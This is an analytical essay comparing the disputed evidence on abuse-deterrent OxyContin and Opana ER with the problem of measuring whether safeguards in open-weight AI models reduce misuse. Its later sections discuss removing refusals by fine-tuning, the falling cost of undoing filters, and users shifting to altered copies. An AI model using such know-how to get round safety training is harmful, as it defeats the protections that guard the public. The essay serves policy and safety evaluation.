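Researchers had an unusually good chance to compare abuse before and after OxyContin's reformulation because the switch was fast. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet in August 2010, and by December the new one accounted for 91% of prescriptions for brand-name extended-release oxycodone. But the four studies FDA required were all observational, so the researchers did not control who took which drug.

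The first study, published as *Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* (2023), covered 66,897 assessments for substance use treatment at 34 sites in ten states. The people being assessed answered a computer questionnaire about which drugs they had abused in the past 30 days and by which route. The study compared the two years up to June 2010 with the four years from January 2011, leaving out the six-month changeover.

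About 30% is a fairer summary of the fall in snorting and injection than the drop of up to 52% reported by MDedge, a medical news site. In the published account, the 52% is a statistical model's estimate of the sudden fall between the last quarter before the changeover and the first quarter after it. Averaged over the full periods before and after, the share of people reporting non-oral abuse of OxyContin fell by 30.7% (95% confidence interval 9.5% to 46.9%). Per tablet dispensed, the sudden fall was 32.2% and the average fall was 29.3%.

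The sites recorded 989 reports of non-oral OxyContin abuse in the two years before the changeover, about 495 a year, and 2,866 in the four years after it, about 717 a year. The share of assessments that reported such abuse still fell, because the number of assessments grew faster than the number of reports. Someone who saw only the number of reports might have concluded that the new tablet had made abuse worse.

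OxyContin's decline was earlier and larger than any among the comparators. Per tablet dispensed, non-oral abuse of extended-release morphine also fell, but not until 2012, and abuse of a group of other strong opioids rose. The timing is good evidence that the new tablet reduced abuse, since a gradual national trend would be unlikely to make abuse of one drug drop suddenly just as its formulation changed.

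Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021) reports that FDA staff called the evidence for a fall in non-oral abuse "fairly compelling", though mainly for people with advanced substance use disorders. The staff were not persuaded that total abuse of OxyContin had fallen. Bloomberg's *Abuse-Deterrent OxyContin's Benefit Unclear Years After Approval* reports that oral abuse rose slightly, which may have offset some of the fall in non-oral abuse.

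The second study covered 308,465 calls to poison centres about intentional exposure to opioids. MDedge reports that calls about OxyContin fell by up to 28% immediately after the reformulation. The FDA found no robust evidence that the new tablet, rather than wider trends, caused the fall, according to conclusions quoted in *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (Wolfe, 2020), testimony for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Calls are also a poor measure of the worst outcomes, because probably only a small fraction of overdoses lead to a call, and a call is unlikely when someone dies quickly and alone.

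The third study covered 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other treatment programmes. Abuse of OxyContin fell by up to 27% compared with other opioids, according to MDedge. But the study had no information on how people took the drug, so nobody could check whether the fall was in snorting and injection, the routes the new tablet should affect. The FDA judged the results mixed and not compelling.

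The fourth study compared how overdose rates changed after the reformulation among 297,836 people who received OxyContin and 659,673 who received a comparator, such as extended-release morphine, fentanyl patches or methadone. It used insurance claims linked to national death records. The ratio between the two changes ranged from 0.90 to 1.22, depending on the database and comparator. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and higher figures favour OxyContin. FDA concluded that the study did not show a lower risk of overdose.

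Purdue pointed out that overdoses did fall among patients who took no opioid except OxyContin. FDA staff agreed but said such patients were uncommon, according to Bloomberg's *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020). The study also left out people who took only pills prescribed to someone else, although these people are a large part of the problem the new tablet was meant to address.

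### The votes, and why the cause stayed uncertain

In September 2020 FDA asked 28 outside advisers whether the new tablet had meaningfully reduced three things, compared with the old one. A history of FDA's opioid decisions, commissioned by FDA (2023), records the votes:

| Outcome | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of OxyContin by one or more non-oral routes | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Overall abuse of OxyContin | 2 | 26 | 0 |
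| Risk of opioid overdose | 1 | 26 | 1 |

Most advisers who voted yes on the first question cited the study of treatment assessments, though few thought the evidence was better than moderate. In the other two votes, the advisers did not find the evidence of an effect on overall abuse or overdose convincing, but this doesn't establish that the tablet had no effect. They also never agreed on how large a reduction would count as meaningful.

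The new tablet's effect on abuse was hard to isolate, mainly because so much else had changed. When the tablet went on sale, the authorities were cracking down on "pill-mill" doctors, more treatment centres were opening, and public health campaigns against opioid abuse were starting. Opioid prescriptions peaked at 260 million in 2012 and fell by 41% over the next seven years. Some of these changes would probably have reduced OxyContin abuse even if Purdue had kept the old tablet.

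Comparing OxyContin with other opioids solves this problem only if outside forces affect them all equally. If the police had concentrated on OxyContin, for example, its abuse would have fallen faster than morphine's for reasons unrelated to the new tablet. Some patients may also have chosen fast-acting oxycodone instead, changing who took OxyContin. Some advisers suspected that users had moved to heroin, which would make OxyContin figures a poor guide to total harm.

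The data sources were changing too. Treatment centres joined and left the surveillance networks, and funding or court referrals could change who was assessed. People also misidentified the pills they had taken. The FDA warned in 2017 that such errors might be substantial and depend on the order in which a questionnaire listed the products. A larger sample would not have fixed these problems. With 308,465 calls, random error was a much smaller problem than not knowing why people had called.

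### Ten years to an answer

The advisers voted ten years and five months after FDA approved the new tablet. FDA had scheduled an earlier public meeting for them in July 2015 to review Purdue's postmarket studies, after the company asked in October 2014 to change the label to promote the tablet's benefits. Purdue received FDA's briefing materials in June and then withdrew its request, so FDA cancelled the meeting.

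In March 2016 FDA sent Purdue a new letter requiring studies, and Purdue submitted the last study in September 2019. The data in the study of treatment assessments end in December 2014, so even the best evidence was nearly six years old when the advisers saw it.

FDA did not ask the advisers to vote on labelling claims, according to Citeline's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*, and its final decision on the label was still pending in February 2021. The history that FDA commissioned, published in January 2023, reports the votes but no later label change. Before the 2020 meeting, no opioid's label had stated that abuse had actually fallen.

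Meanwhile, doctors were prescribing the tablet under a label that called it abuse-deterrent, and many misunderstood the term. FDA's briefing document for the meeting included a survey of 320 opioid prescribers. Nearly half wrongly believed that such drugs were less addictive or had been proven to reduce oral abuse, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. Only a third knew that these drugs were as addictive as other opioids.

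Other opioid studies have taken even longer. In 2013 FDA ordered makers of extended-release and long-acting opioids to study the risks of long-term use, a separate question from abuse deterrence. McAninch (2025) explains in *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape* that FDA replaced the original five requirements with eleven in 2016. Eight of the eleven called for supporting studies, mostly to develop and check outcome measures, such as a questionnaire on misuse and a method for recognising overdoses in medical records. The two main studies used only some of these measures.

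FDA's advisers discussed the main results in May 2025, twelve years after the original order. On July 31, FDA (2025) announced that it was requiring manufacturers to update their prescribing information on long-term use. Nearly all the delay in this case was in producing the evidence.

A ten-year postmarket study of an AI model would be almost useless to anyone deciding whether to release the next one. If open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, the study would end many generations after the model it assessed.

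### What could be counted for a released model

A study of a protected model would also lack a clean changeover like OxyContin's, because people who prefer an unprotected model can keep using one. The new model will usually be more capable as well as better protected, so it will be hard to tell which change affected misuse. A developer could release protected and unprotected versions together to get a fair comparison, but that would defeat the purpose of the protection. The most realistic comparison is with a model of similar ability, released at about the same time with ordinary refusal training.

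Altered copies are the easiest thing to count. On public hosting sites such as Hugging Face, people who upload a modified model often name the original and advertise that their version no longer refuses. There would probably be many to count, since Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Researchers could directly check a developer's claim that a new model resists tampering by recording how soon the first such copy appears, then testing whether it complies with harmful requests and has kept its abilities.

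A count of altered copies would be a much weaker measure of misuse. Each OxyContin tablet has to be crushed separately, but one person can remove a model's refusals and let everyone else download the result. If a new protection cut the number of altered copies from 200 to one, and that one worked well, people who wanted a model without refusals would have lost very little. The count would also miss any copy that its maker kept private.

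Downloads are the nearest equivalent to tablets dispensed, and researchers would need download counts to compare a popular model with an obscure one. But a tablet is used once, while a downloaded model can be used indefinitely and copied without another download. Automated systems may also download the same files repeatedly. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b therefore don't necessarily mean three million users. If repeated downloads inflate the count, dividing the number of altered copies by it would make a model look safer than it is.

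Incident reports are closer to actual harm. They resemble the side-effect reports that FDA collects from companies, doctors and patients. FDA uses those to spot new problems but not to calculate how common a problem is, because publicity affects whether people report and FDA never hears about many events. AI incidents are also hard to trace to a particular model. A fraud victim, for example, may not know whether a model wrote a convincing message, let alone which one, and people filing reports might then name whichever model is best known.

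Traces of a model's origin could reduce that confusion. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so someone who has an altered file can compare it with the original and establish where it came from. The comparison may show no connection if someone trained a different model on the original's answers, and it doesn't help when the only evidence is text or an image. A developer can try to build in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the output that a detector can recognise, but a user who can train away refusals may be able to train away the watermark too.

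Tracing also tends to catch careless people, so a fall in the misuse traced to a model might mean that people were misusing it less or that they had become better at hiding it. The OxyContin researchers had a milder version of this problem, since they could count only people who called a poison centre or turned up for treatment.

### Harms too rare or too hidden to count

Even accurate records may contain too few cases of an uncommon harm to show whether it fell. *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018* compares privately insured patients who started on abuse-deterrent opioids with others on conventional long-acting ones. Only 18 overdoses occurred in six months of follow-up. The estimated risk of overdose with the abuse-deterrent drugs was 0.87 times the risk with the conventional ones, but the confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 3.24. The data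 were therefore consistent with anything from a reduction of about three-quarters to more than a tripling.

The harms that most worry AI developers would be rarer still. Suppose, for illustration, that an unprotected model would contribute to one biological attack every ten years on average. The expected number in three years is 0.3, and if attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^−0.3, or about 74%. Three years without an attack would be the most likely outcome even if the protection did nothing. A period without attacks would be reasonably strong evidence if it had less than a 5% chance of occurring without any protection. Researchers would have to wait about thirty years for that.

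Other harms may be common but hard to detect. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no logs to search. Hosting companies that run open-weight models may keep logs, but people who misuse the models have good reason to avoid those companies. Sexual images of children made with altered image generators sometimes reach the police or child-protection hotlines, so investigators can count some of them, but not the ones people keep to themselves.

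For biological weapons, then, no developer could honestly write "shown to reduce misuse" based on a few years' incident counts. A developer might more realistically make a claim about tampering, by showing that working copies without refusals appeared later than for a named comparator, or that fewer people downloaded them. To extend that claim to misuse, the developer would need evidence that people who failed to get an altered copy did less harm as a result. The OxyContin studies could not establish the equivalent for overdoses, even with insurance records on nearly a million patients.

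## What happens when people find a way round

Reformulated OxyContin probably reduced snorting and injection, though nobody could show that it prevented overdoses. The maker of Opana ER, a rival painkiller, made its pill harder to crush about a year and a half later, with worse results. People snorted it less, but a larger share of those who abused it injected it, which can spread HIV and hepatitis C.

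### A harder tablet without a claim

Opana ER was Endo Pharmaceuticals' extended-release brand of oxymorphone, an opioid about ten times as potent as morphine when injected. FDA approved the original tablet in 2006 and a crush-resistant version in December 2011. The new tablet, which Endo intended to resist both snorting and injection, replaced the old one in early 2012. Like reformulated OxyContin, it contained polyethylene oxide, a polymer that makes tablets hard and forms a thick gel in liquid.

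FDA let Endo sell the new tablet but not describe it as abuse-deterrent. *Regulatory History of Opana ER* (Fields, 2017) reports that the agency found in 2011 that Endo's studies did not support such a claim, and refused again after Endo applied in 2013 with early data from the market. Endo had also asked FDA to rule that the old tablet had been withdrawn for safety reasons, which would have removed the generic copies. Purdue won a similar ruling for OxyContin in 2013, but FDA turned Endo down the same year because it saw too little evidence that the old tablet carried a higher risk of abuse.

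Endo asked again in January 2016, but only for a claim about snorting. By then FDA had reports of serious illness among people who injected the tablet, and it planned a public meeting of its advisers. Endo withdrew the request that August.

### What the tests had and had not shown

The new tablet resisted crushing and grinding better than most of the products Endo compared it with, and about as well as reformulated OxyContin. The evidence that it resisted injection was much weaker. Before approval, Endo had compared how much opioid could be drawn into a syringe from the old and new tablets, but under only one set of conditions. The new tablet yielded 26% of its opioid and the old one 0.4%, so the new tablet was easier to inject on that test.

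In 2016 the FDA's laboratory extracted up to 79% of the opioid from the new tablet within half an hour, above the 50% cut-off in the agency's later rule for generics.

The tablet did well when researchers tested how much people liked snorting it. Thirty-eight recreational users gave the crushed tablet an average peak rating of 70.3, compared with 87.8 for the same dose of plain oxymorphone powder and 50.3 for a placebo. The protection therefore cut liking above the neutral score of 50 by 46%, from 37.8 points to 20.3. James Tolliver, who presented the study alongside Fields in March 2017, said it predicted that people would snort the new tablet less than the old one.

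That prediction was right, but it covered only one route. Tolliver also pointed out that only about 10% of swallowed oxymorphone reaches the bloodstream, so swallowing the tablet gives a poor high. If snorting also became unrewarding and people could still prepare the tablet for injection, some might inject it instead. FDA staff made this argument five years after the tablet went on sale, when people had already shifted from snorting to injecting.

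### From snorting to injecting

Two of the sources that FDA staff examined, poison-centre calls and treatment surveys, show the change. The "before" figures come from 2010–2011 for the calls and late 2011 for the surveys. The "after" figures for both come from mid-2013 to mid-2016.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-centre calls about Opana ER abuse that involved snorting or inhaling | 34% | 21% |
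| Poison-centre calls about Opana ER abuse that involved injecting | 7% | 29% |
| People entering treatment who injected Opana ER, among those who had abused it in the past month | 17% | 38% |

The call figures come from only 290 calls before the reformulation and 190 after, and about a fifth of callers did not say how the drug was taken. But a separate study of people assessed for treatment found a similar shift, which did not occur with the comparison opioids. McAninch, who reviewed the studies for the FDA, described the data as "compelling" evidence that the reformulation had caused the shift among people who abused Opana ER.

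The evidence is less clear on whether the new tablet increased injecting overall. Injection of Opana ER was already rising before the change, and Tennessee accounted for much of the later increase. People injected generic copies of the old tablet at similar rates, which suggests that some people who injected the new tablet would have injected the old one. The comparison is imperfect because people often confused the oxymorphone products.

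### The outbreak in Scott County

In January 2015, health officials in Indiana began investigating 11 cases of HIV in a rural county that usually had fewer than five a year. By April 21 they had found 135 in a community of 4,200 people, as Conrad, Bradley and colleagues (2015) reported in *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone*. Of those patients, 108 said they injected drugs, and all of them named oxymorphone as their drug of choice. The total reached 181 by November.

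Early reports conflicted with later ones about which tablet people were using. Conrad and colleagues wrote that it was most often one "not designed to resist crushing or dissolving". But *Multiple injections per injection episode*, by Broz, Zibbell and colleagues, reports interviews with 25 people in the county who injected drugs. All 25 had injected the reformulated Opana ER, and 22 had mainly used it in the past year. The interviewees described a hard tablet that turned to gel, which fits the new version. The interviews are better evidence because the researchers asked about the tablets in detail, although 25 volunteers may not represent everyone in the outbreak.

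Some of them said they had started injecting because they could no longer snort the drug. "It pretty much forced me to have to inject," one said in an interview quoted in *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER* (Brooks, 2017), a presentation from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The public radio station WGLT (2016) reported on another man who had switched from snorting to injecting. He injected as often as five times a day, often shared needles, and tested positive for HIV in early 2015.

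The gel then made injecting more dangerous. It made each dose too bulky to fit in a common syringe, so people typically injected two to four times in a sitting. A tablet cost $120 to $160, and many users pooled their money and shared both the drug and the equipment. Broz and colleagues heard of people injecting up to 35 times a day. Oxymorphone itself contributed to the frequent injecting, because its effects wore off quickly and withdrawal was severe.

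The outbreak had other causes too. Indiana had no syringe exchange until April 2015, and people reported sharing syringes less after an exchange opened in the county. The repeated injections seen with Opana ER also occurred with other extended-release and abuse-deterrent pills, as *Prescription opioid injection among young people who inject drugs*, a study in New York City, describes.

### Harm from the protective ingredient

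The new tablet also caused a harm that nobody had linked to Opana ER before. In August 2012 a kidney specialist in Tennessee reported three unexplained cases of a rare disorder in which small clots form in the blood vessels and damage red blood cells. State investigators had found 15 cases by the end of October. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* (Marder, Kirschke and colleagues, 2013) compared these patients with 28 other people who injected drugs. Fourteen of the 15 patients had recently injected the new tablet, as had eight of the 28 others. The earliest diagnosis came in April 2012, about two months after the tablet reached the market.

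Experiments on guinea pigs later pointed to the polymer. FDA scientists injected the animals with only the tablet's inactive ingredients, and the animals developed damaged red blood cells and kidney injury. The case report *Thrombotic Microangiopathy Secondary to Intravenous Abuse of Opana® ER* adds that injected oxymorphone alone is not known to cause the disorder. But doctors did not see the disorder in Scott County and have rarely seen it with other opioids that contain the polymer. The way people prepared the tablets or the type of polymer may matter.

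Premarket tests of whether a tablet deters abuse would not have revealed this, because none of them measures how the protection affects people who defeat it.

### Vote and withdrawal

In March 2017 FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. Pink Sheet's *Opana ER Looking At REMS* reports that some advisers wanted the drug off the market, while others thought tight limits on prescribing would be enough. Some advisers also urged FDA to prioritize deterring injection over other routes, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Strategy On Abuse-Deterrent Opioids Needs Rethinking, Panelists Say*.

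On June 8, 2017, the FDA asked Endo to take the reformulated tablet off the market (FDA, 2017). The agency had never moved to withdraw an opioid painkiller because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July (Brennan, 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*). The company immediately stopped making the tablet and planned to stop shipping it after September 1 (Pink Sheet, *Opana ER*).

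FDA had described this danger in its guidance of April 2015, while the Indiana outbreak was still growing. The agency told companies to consider which other routes users might turn to if a deterrent blocked one, and gave the example of a pill that deters snorting but can still be injected. It also said it might revise a label if later data showed a shift to a riskier route.

FDA had refused Opana ER a deterrence claim, so there was none to revise. The refusal kept doctors from reading an unsupported claim on the label, but the tablet still changed how people took the drug. Likewise, an accurate model card can stop customers from trusting a weak protection without changing what anyone does with the weights.

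### Where the users of a protected model might go

Protecting a model could also push some users to a worse workaround. Suppose a developer makes rewording a prompt much less likely to get past the model's refusals. Some users will give up, but others will look for an altered copy with the refusals removed. Someone who gets that copy for one forbidden answer could then use it for any other forbidden request.

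Nobody has measured how often people who misuse open-weight models switch to another method when one is blocked. Tests such as TamperBench measure how well a model resists each kind of attack, which can help identify the easiest method left. To predict a shift, researchers would also need to know which methods people use now and what they do when one stops working. The FDA had no such prediction for Opana ER, although it had much of the information needed to make one.

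### What it costs to undo a filter

People were injecting the new Opana ER within weeks of its release. A model's protection might last longer, but undoing it gets cheaper every year. Circumvention cost is the money someone needs to bring a protected model back to a stated level of harmful capability. A calculation from July 2026 puts this at about $200 for the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*, counting only the cost of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimated under $100 for one of the same attacks.

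The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year. It also estimates that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together these would make training 4.2 times cheaper each year. If a barrier must still cost B dollars to break after t years, and costs fall by a factor of r each year, breaking it today must cost:

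**B × r^t**

For a barrier that stays above $10,000 for three years, the two rates give very different answers:

| Yearly fall in cost | Calculation | Cost needed today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware only) | 10,000 × 1.4³ | about $27,000 |
| 4.2-fold (hardware and methods) | 10,000 × 4.2³ | about $740,000 |

At the slower rate, a barrier that costs $200 to break would have to become about 140 times as expensive to break, and at the faster rate about 3,700 times.

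### How far to trust the calculation

The $200 is the price of the largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. That attack did not fully defeat the filter, so fully defeating it could cost more. The figure also excludes the cost of finding hazardous text, although once somebody has published a suitable collection, later attackers can use it for free.

The faster rate of decline probably doesn't apply to fine-tuning. It comes from the cost of training a model from scratch, where a developer can adopt a better design and better data. Someone who tampers with a released model has to work with its existing design, so the hardware rate is a more natural starting point.

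The faster rate does affect the maximum value of any protection, because nobody would pay more to repair a model than to train an equivalent one. Evo 2 cost an estimated $10 million to train. If that cost fell 4.2-fold a year, training an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 after a little over three years, compared with almost fourteen years if it fell 1.4-fold a year.

Neither rate accounts for sudden drops, such as the one that came when Qi and colleagues attacked TAR more thoroughly than its developers had. The biggest drop comes when someone publishes a working altered copy of the model for anyone to download.

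The effect of model size is also uncertain. The *Deep Ignorance* models had about 7 billion parameters, and many open-weight models are far larger. If circumvention cost rises as a power k of model size, then:

**cost = $200 × (parameters ÷ 7 billion)^k**

If k is 1, breaking a model ten times as large costs ten times as much. For a model with 700 billion parameters, the cost would reach the $27,000 barrier if k were about 1.07, and the $740,000 barrier if k were about 1.8. For a model with 70 billion parameters, k would have to be above 2 for the cost to reach even $27,000.

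No one had published a measurement of k when the July calculation appeared. In the protein study that followed in October, restoring a model 20 times as large took at least 30 times as much computing. That suggests a k of at least 1.1, just enough for the lower barrier at 700 billion parameters. But the largest protein model had only 3 billion parameters, and language models may behave differently. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which would reduce k.

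Finally, the calculation assumes that money is the obstacle. Until recently, skill was an obstacle too, because an attacker had to set up a training run, choose the settings and work out why it had failed. AI agents can now do much of this. These agents will keep improving after a model's release, while the protection in its weights stays the same. A developer who tested a model against amateurs in 2026 therefore can't assume that amateurs in 2028 will be no more capable.

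Whether $10,000 is the right barrier depends on the misuse. That cost would probably stop most people who want a model to write abusive messages, but it might not stop a group already paying for a laboratory.

### Claims with an expiry date

When a drug's protection fails, the FDA can have the label changed or ask the company to stop selling the drug. A regulator could have a false claim about a model corrected, and might get hosting sites to take down the weights, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Those copies may also include the old model card, so someone could read a claim years after the developer had retracted it.

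Developers could allow for this by dating their claims. If breaking a protection costs C dollars today, the number of years before the cost falls to B dollars is:

**ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)**

Suppose tests show that undoing a filter costs $100,000, and the developer claims that it keeps out anyone with less than $10,000. At a 1.4-fold yearly decline the claim would hold for 6.8 years, and at 4.2-fold for 1.6 years. A cautious developer would choose the shorter period and might write:

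> In tests completed in December 2026, the cheapest attack we found cost $100,000 in computing. We will retest by June 2028, and this figure should not be relied on after that date.

The developer should also retest early if someone publishes a stronger attack, a suitable set of training data or a working altered copy of the model. FDA's rules for revising labels also depend on new evidence, but the agency can be slow to act on it. Nearly five years passed between FDA's first warning about injecting the new Opana ER, in October 2012, and its request to withdraw the drug. A claim with an expiry date lapses unless the developer retests the model.

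Copies of a model remain in use after the claim about its protection expires. If a developer considers a model safe to release only because its protection works, and expects that protection to last 18 months, releasing it means deciding to let people have the unprotected model in 18 months.

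## What happens when people switch to another product

People who could no longer snort Opana ER often found another way to take it, while some OxyContin users switched to heroin. Heroin deaths in the United States had been fairly steady for a decade when Purdue replaced the old OxyContin tablet in August 2010. Over the next four years the death rate more than tripled, though economists still disagree about how much of that rise the new tablet caused.

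### What people in treatment reported

In July 2012, Theodore Cicero, Matthew Ellis and Hilary Surratt published a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine about their survey of more than 2,500 opioid users entering treatment between July 2009 and March 2012. Over that period, fewer people named OxyContin as their main drug, but heroin use nearly doubled, according to the advocacy group Drug Policy Alliance. In Washington University's *How fixing one drug problem inadvertently boosted another*, Cicero called the new tablet "very successful" at reducing snorting and injection of OxyContin, but said it had contributed to "a huge surge in the use of heroin".

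A later, larger study, *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States* (Cicero and Ellis, 2015), surveyed 10,784 patients, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. The share who had used OxyContin in the past month fell from 45.1% in 2009 to 26.0% in 2012, then stopped falling. Cicero and Ellis also interviewed 153 people who had used the old tablet. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) notes that a third of them had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third had moved to heroin. That is about 36 people, or 23% of those interviewed.

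The interviews are good evidence that some people switched because of the new tablet. But people in treatment may not be typical, and surveys like these can't measure how many deaths the switching caused.

### Comparing states

Purdue changed the tablet everywhere at once, which made it hard to find a comparison group, so Alpert and colleagues estimated deaths by comparing states. In national surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in states like Rhode Island, where more people had been misusing the old one.

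The method has three steps:

1. Measure each state's OxyContin misuse before the change.
2. Check that misuse then fell most where it had been highest. It fell by nearly half in the quarter of states with the most misuse, and rose slightly in the quarter with the least.
3. Compare how heroin deaths changed in high-misuse and low-misuse states, year by year.

For the third step, they fitted this equation:

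**heroin deaths per 100,000 in state s and year t = α_s + γ_t + δ_t × M_s + error**

M_s is the state's earlier rate of OxyContin misuse. The term α_s accounts for permanent differences between states, such as a long-established heroin trade, and γ_t accounts for anything that affected all states equally in a given year, such as a national fall in heroin prices. The coefficient δ_t measures the extra heroin deaths in year t associated with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse, relative to 2009.

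Before the change, δ_t was close to zero, so heroin deaths had been following the same path in both kinds of state. δ_t then rose, and by 2013 each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Rhode Island's misuse rate had been 0.89 points higher than Illinois's, which implies that heroin deaths rose by about 2.2 more per 100,000 there than in Illinois. Before the change, the average state had only about one heroin death per 100,000.

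Alpert and colleagues also estimated the national effect. The heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013, and they calculate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new tablet. That would make the tablet responsible for "as much as 80%" of the growth. This estimate is much less certain than the comparison between states because it depends on predicting heroin deaths in a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

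They tested several other explanations. General painkiller misuse did not predict a rise in heroin deaths once they accounted for OxyContin misuse. Cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern, and heroin prices had not fallen further in the high-misuse states. The result also held when they excluded Florida, where the authorities were closing "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids freely.

Researchers found no detectable change in total overdose deaths. Deaths from oxycodone and similar drugs may have fallen, but deaths from heroin and perhaps fentanyl rose. These estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction.

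### Dating the turn

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested each month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and chose the one where the trends before and after differed most clearly. For heroin deaths, it was September 2010, the month after Purdue switched to the reformulated OxyContin. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn in that quarter, though a general crackdown on prescribing should have reduced them too.

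The change seems to come suspiciously soon after the reformulation. Pharmacies were still selling their remaining stock of old tablets in September, which is why Alpert and colleagues looked for an effect from 2011. Users may have reacted very quickly, or the data may not justify dating the change to a single month.

Evans and colleagues then divided the states by how much oxycodone they had received before the change and by their earlier heroin death rate, a rough measure of how easy heroin was to get. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states where both were high, and deaths from heroin and other opioids combined did not fall there. In the other states, the combined death rate grew more slowly after the change. The new tablet may therefore have saved some lives where heroin was harder to get.

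Their summary makes a stronger claim, that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death". Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018) repeated it. The analysis supports a weaker claim, that the national data could not rule out a one-for-one replacement.

### Other causes of the rise in heroin deaths

Heroin use had begun to rise before 2010, and some researchers conclude that the new tablet was not the main cause of the epidemic. Evans and colleagues report that the inflation-adjusted price of a gram of pure heroin fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012, and that Mexican suppliers had expanded into suburbs and rural areas. Alpert and colleagues reply that a gradual trend doesn't explain why deaths began rising so sharply in 2010.

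Florida's crackdown on pill mills is another possible cause of the rise in heroin deaths, because people had travelled to these clinics from much of the eastern United States. In the states that probably relied on them, the trend in heroin deaths changed most sharply in October 2011, when Florida's full set of restrictions took effect. Heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold in those states, but they also rose 3.5-fold in the others. Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the states that relied on Florida's clinics.

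In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) make the more damaging criticism that earlier national studies could not separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, which was still easy to crush. They separated the two using federal records, released by a court, of every painkiller shipment from 2006 to 2014. They found that OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength.

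Zhang and Guth studied metropolitan areas, which let them compare cities under the same state laws. After OxyContin was reformulated, sales of generic oxycodone rose most where people had misused OxyContin most. The extra generic sales made up for 68% of the extra fall in OxyContin sales there, or 55% by a second method. Heroin deaths rose more in areas with high exposure to generic oxycodone, but not in areas with high exposure to OxyContin. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of the analysis, exposure to OxyContin again appeared to predict heroin deaths. The earlier studies may therefore have attributed to OxyContin the effects of generic oxycodone, which people misused in the same places.

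This evidence has its own weaknesses. The national survey did not ask about generic oxycodone, so Zhang and Guth used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, arguing that users often call generic pills "percs". Exposure to the two drugs was so closely correlated that neither had a statistically significant effect on heroin deaths in the year-by-year analysis. When Zhang and Guth measured recent OxyContin misuse, as Alpert and colleagues had, and compared whole states, the link with heroin reappeared. They accept that some users may have moved to heroin because of the new tablet. They reject the claim that the tablet was the sole cause, but Alpert and colleagues did not make that claim.

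The wider supply of pills may also help explain the shift from prescription to illicit opioid deaths. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, tested which date best explained that shift in West Virginia, a hard-hit state. The peak in the number of tablets shipped, in the third quarter of 2011, fitted better than the reformulation of OxyContin a year earlier. But when they measured shipments by strength, the peak came in late 2012 and fitted worse than the reformulation. The comparison is weak evidence for either explanation, because the dates are close together and the study covers only one state.

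State comparisons can rule out causes that affected every state equally, and the monthly data make a slow trend an unlikely explanation for the whole rise in heroin deaths. Neither can rule out another change that came at about the same time and was largest where OxyContin misuse was high. Falling access to generic oxycodone may have been such a change. The studies also count deaths without following individual users from one drug to another. Together with the interviews, they are good evidence that the new tablet contributed to the rise, but they don't show how much of it the tablet caused.

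The long-run effect is even harder to isolate because fentanyl and other changes had more time to affect the comparison. Between 2009 and 2017, fatal overdoses rose by 27 per 100,000 people in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected, according to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, which summarizes later work by Powell and Pacula. They attribute much of the geographic pattern to the new tablet and find that it raised overall overdose rates where people had misused OxyContin.

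### How a safer pill can leave deaths unchanged

There is less disagreement about total deaths. Neither Alpert and colleagues nor Zhang and Guth found an overall reduction, although Zhang and Guth think most users switched to generic oxycodone. A tablet that is harder to abuse can still save few lives if enough of its users switch to something more dangerous.

An abuse-deterrent tablet can fail to reduce overdose deaths even if only a minority of the people it deters switch to heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. Suppose a new tablet leads 100,000 people to stop misusing painkillers, which prevents about 150 deaths a year. If 30,000 of them take up heroin, about 150 of those will die each year, so the total number of deaths will not fall.

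In general, blocking a product reduces harm only if:

**w × h_s < h_p**

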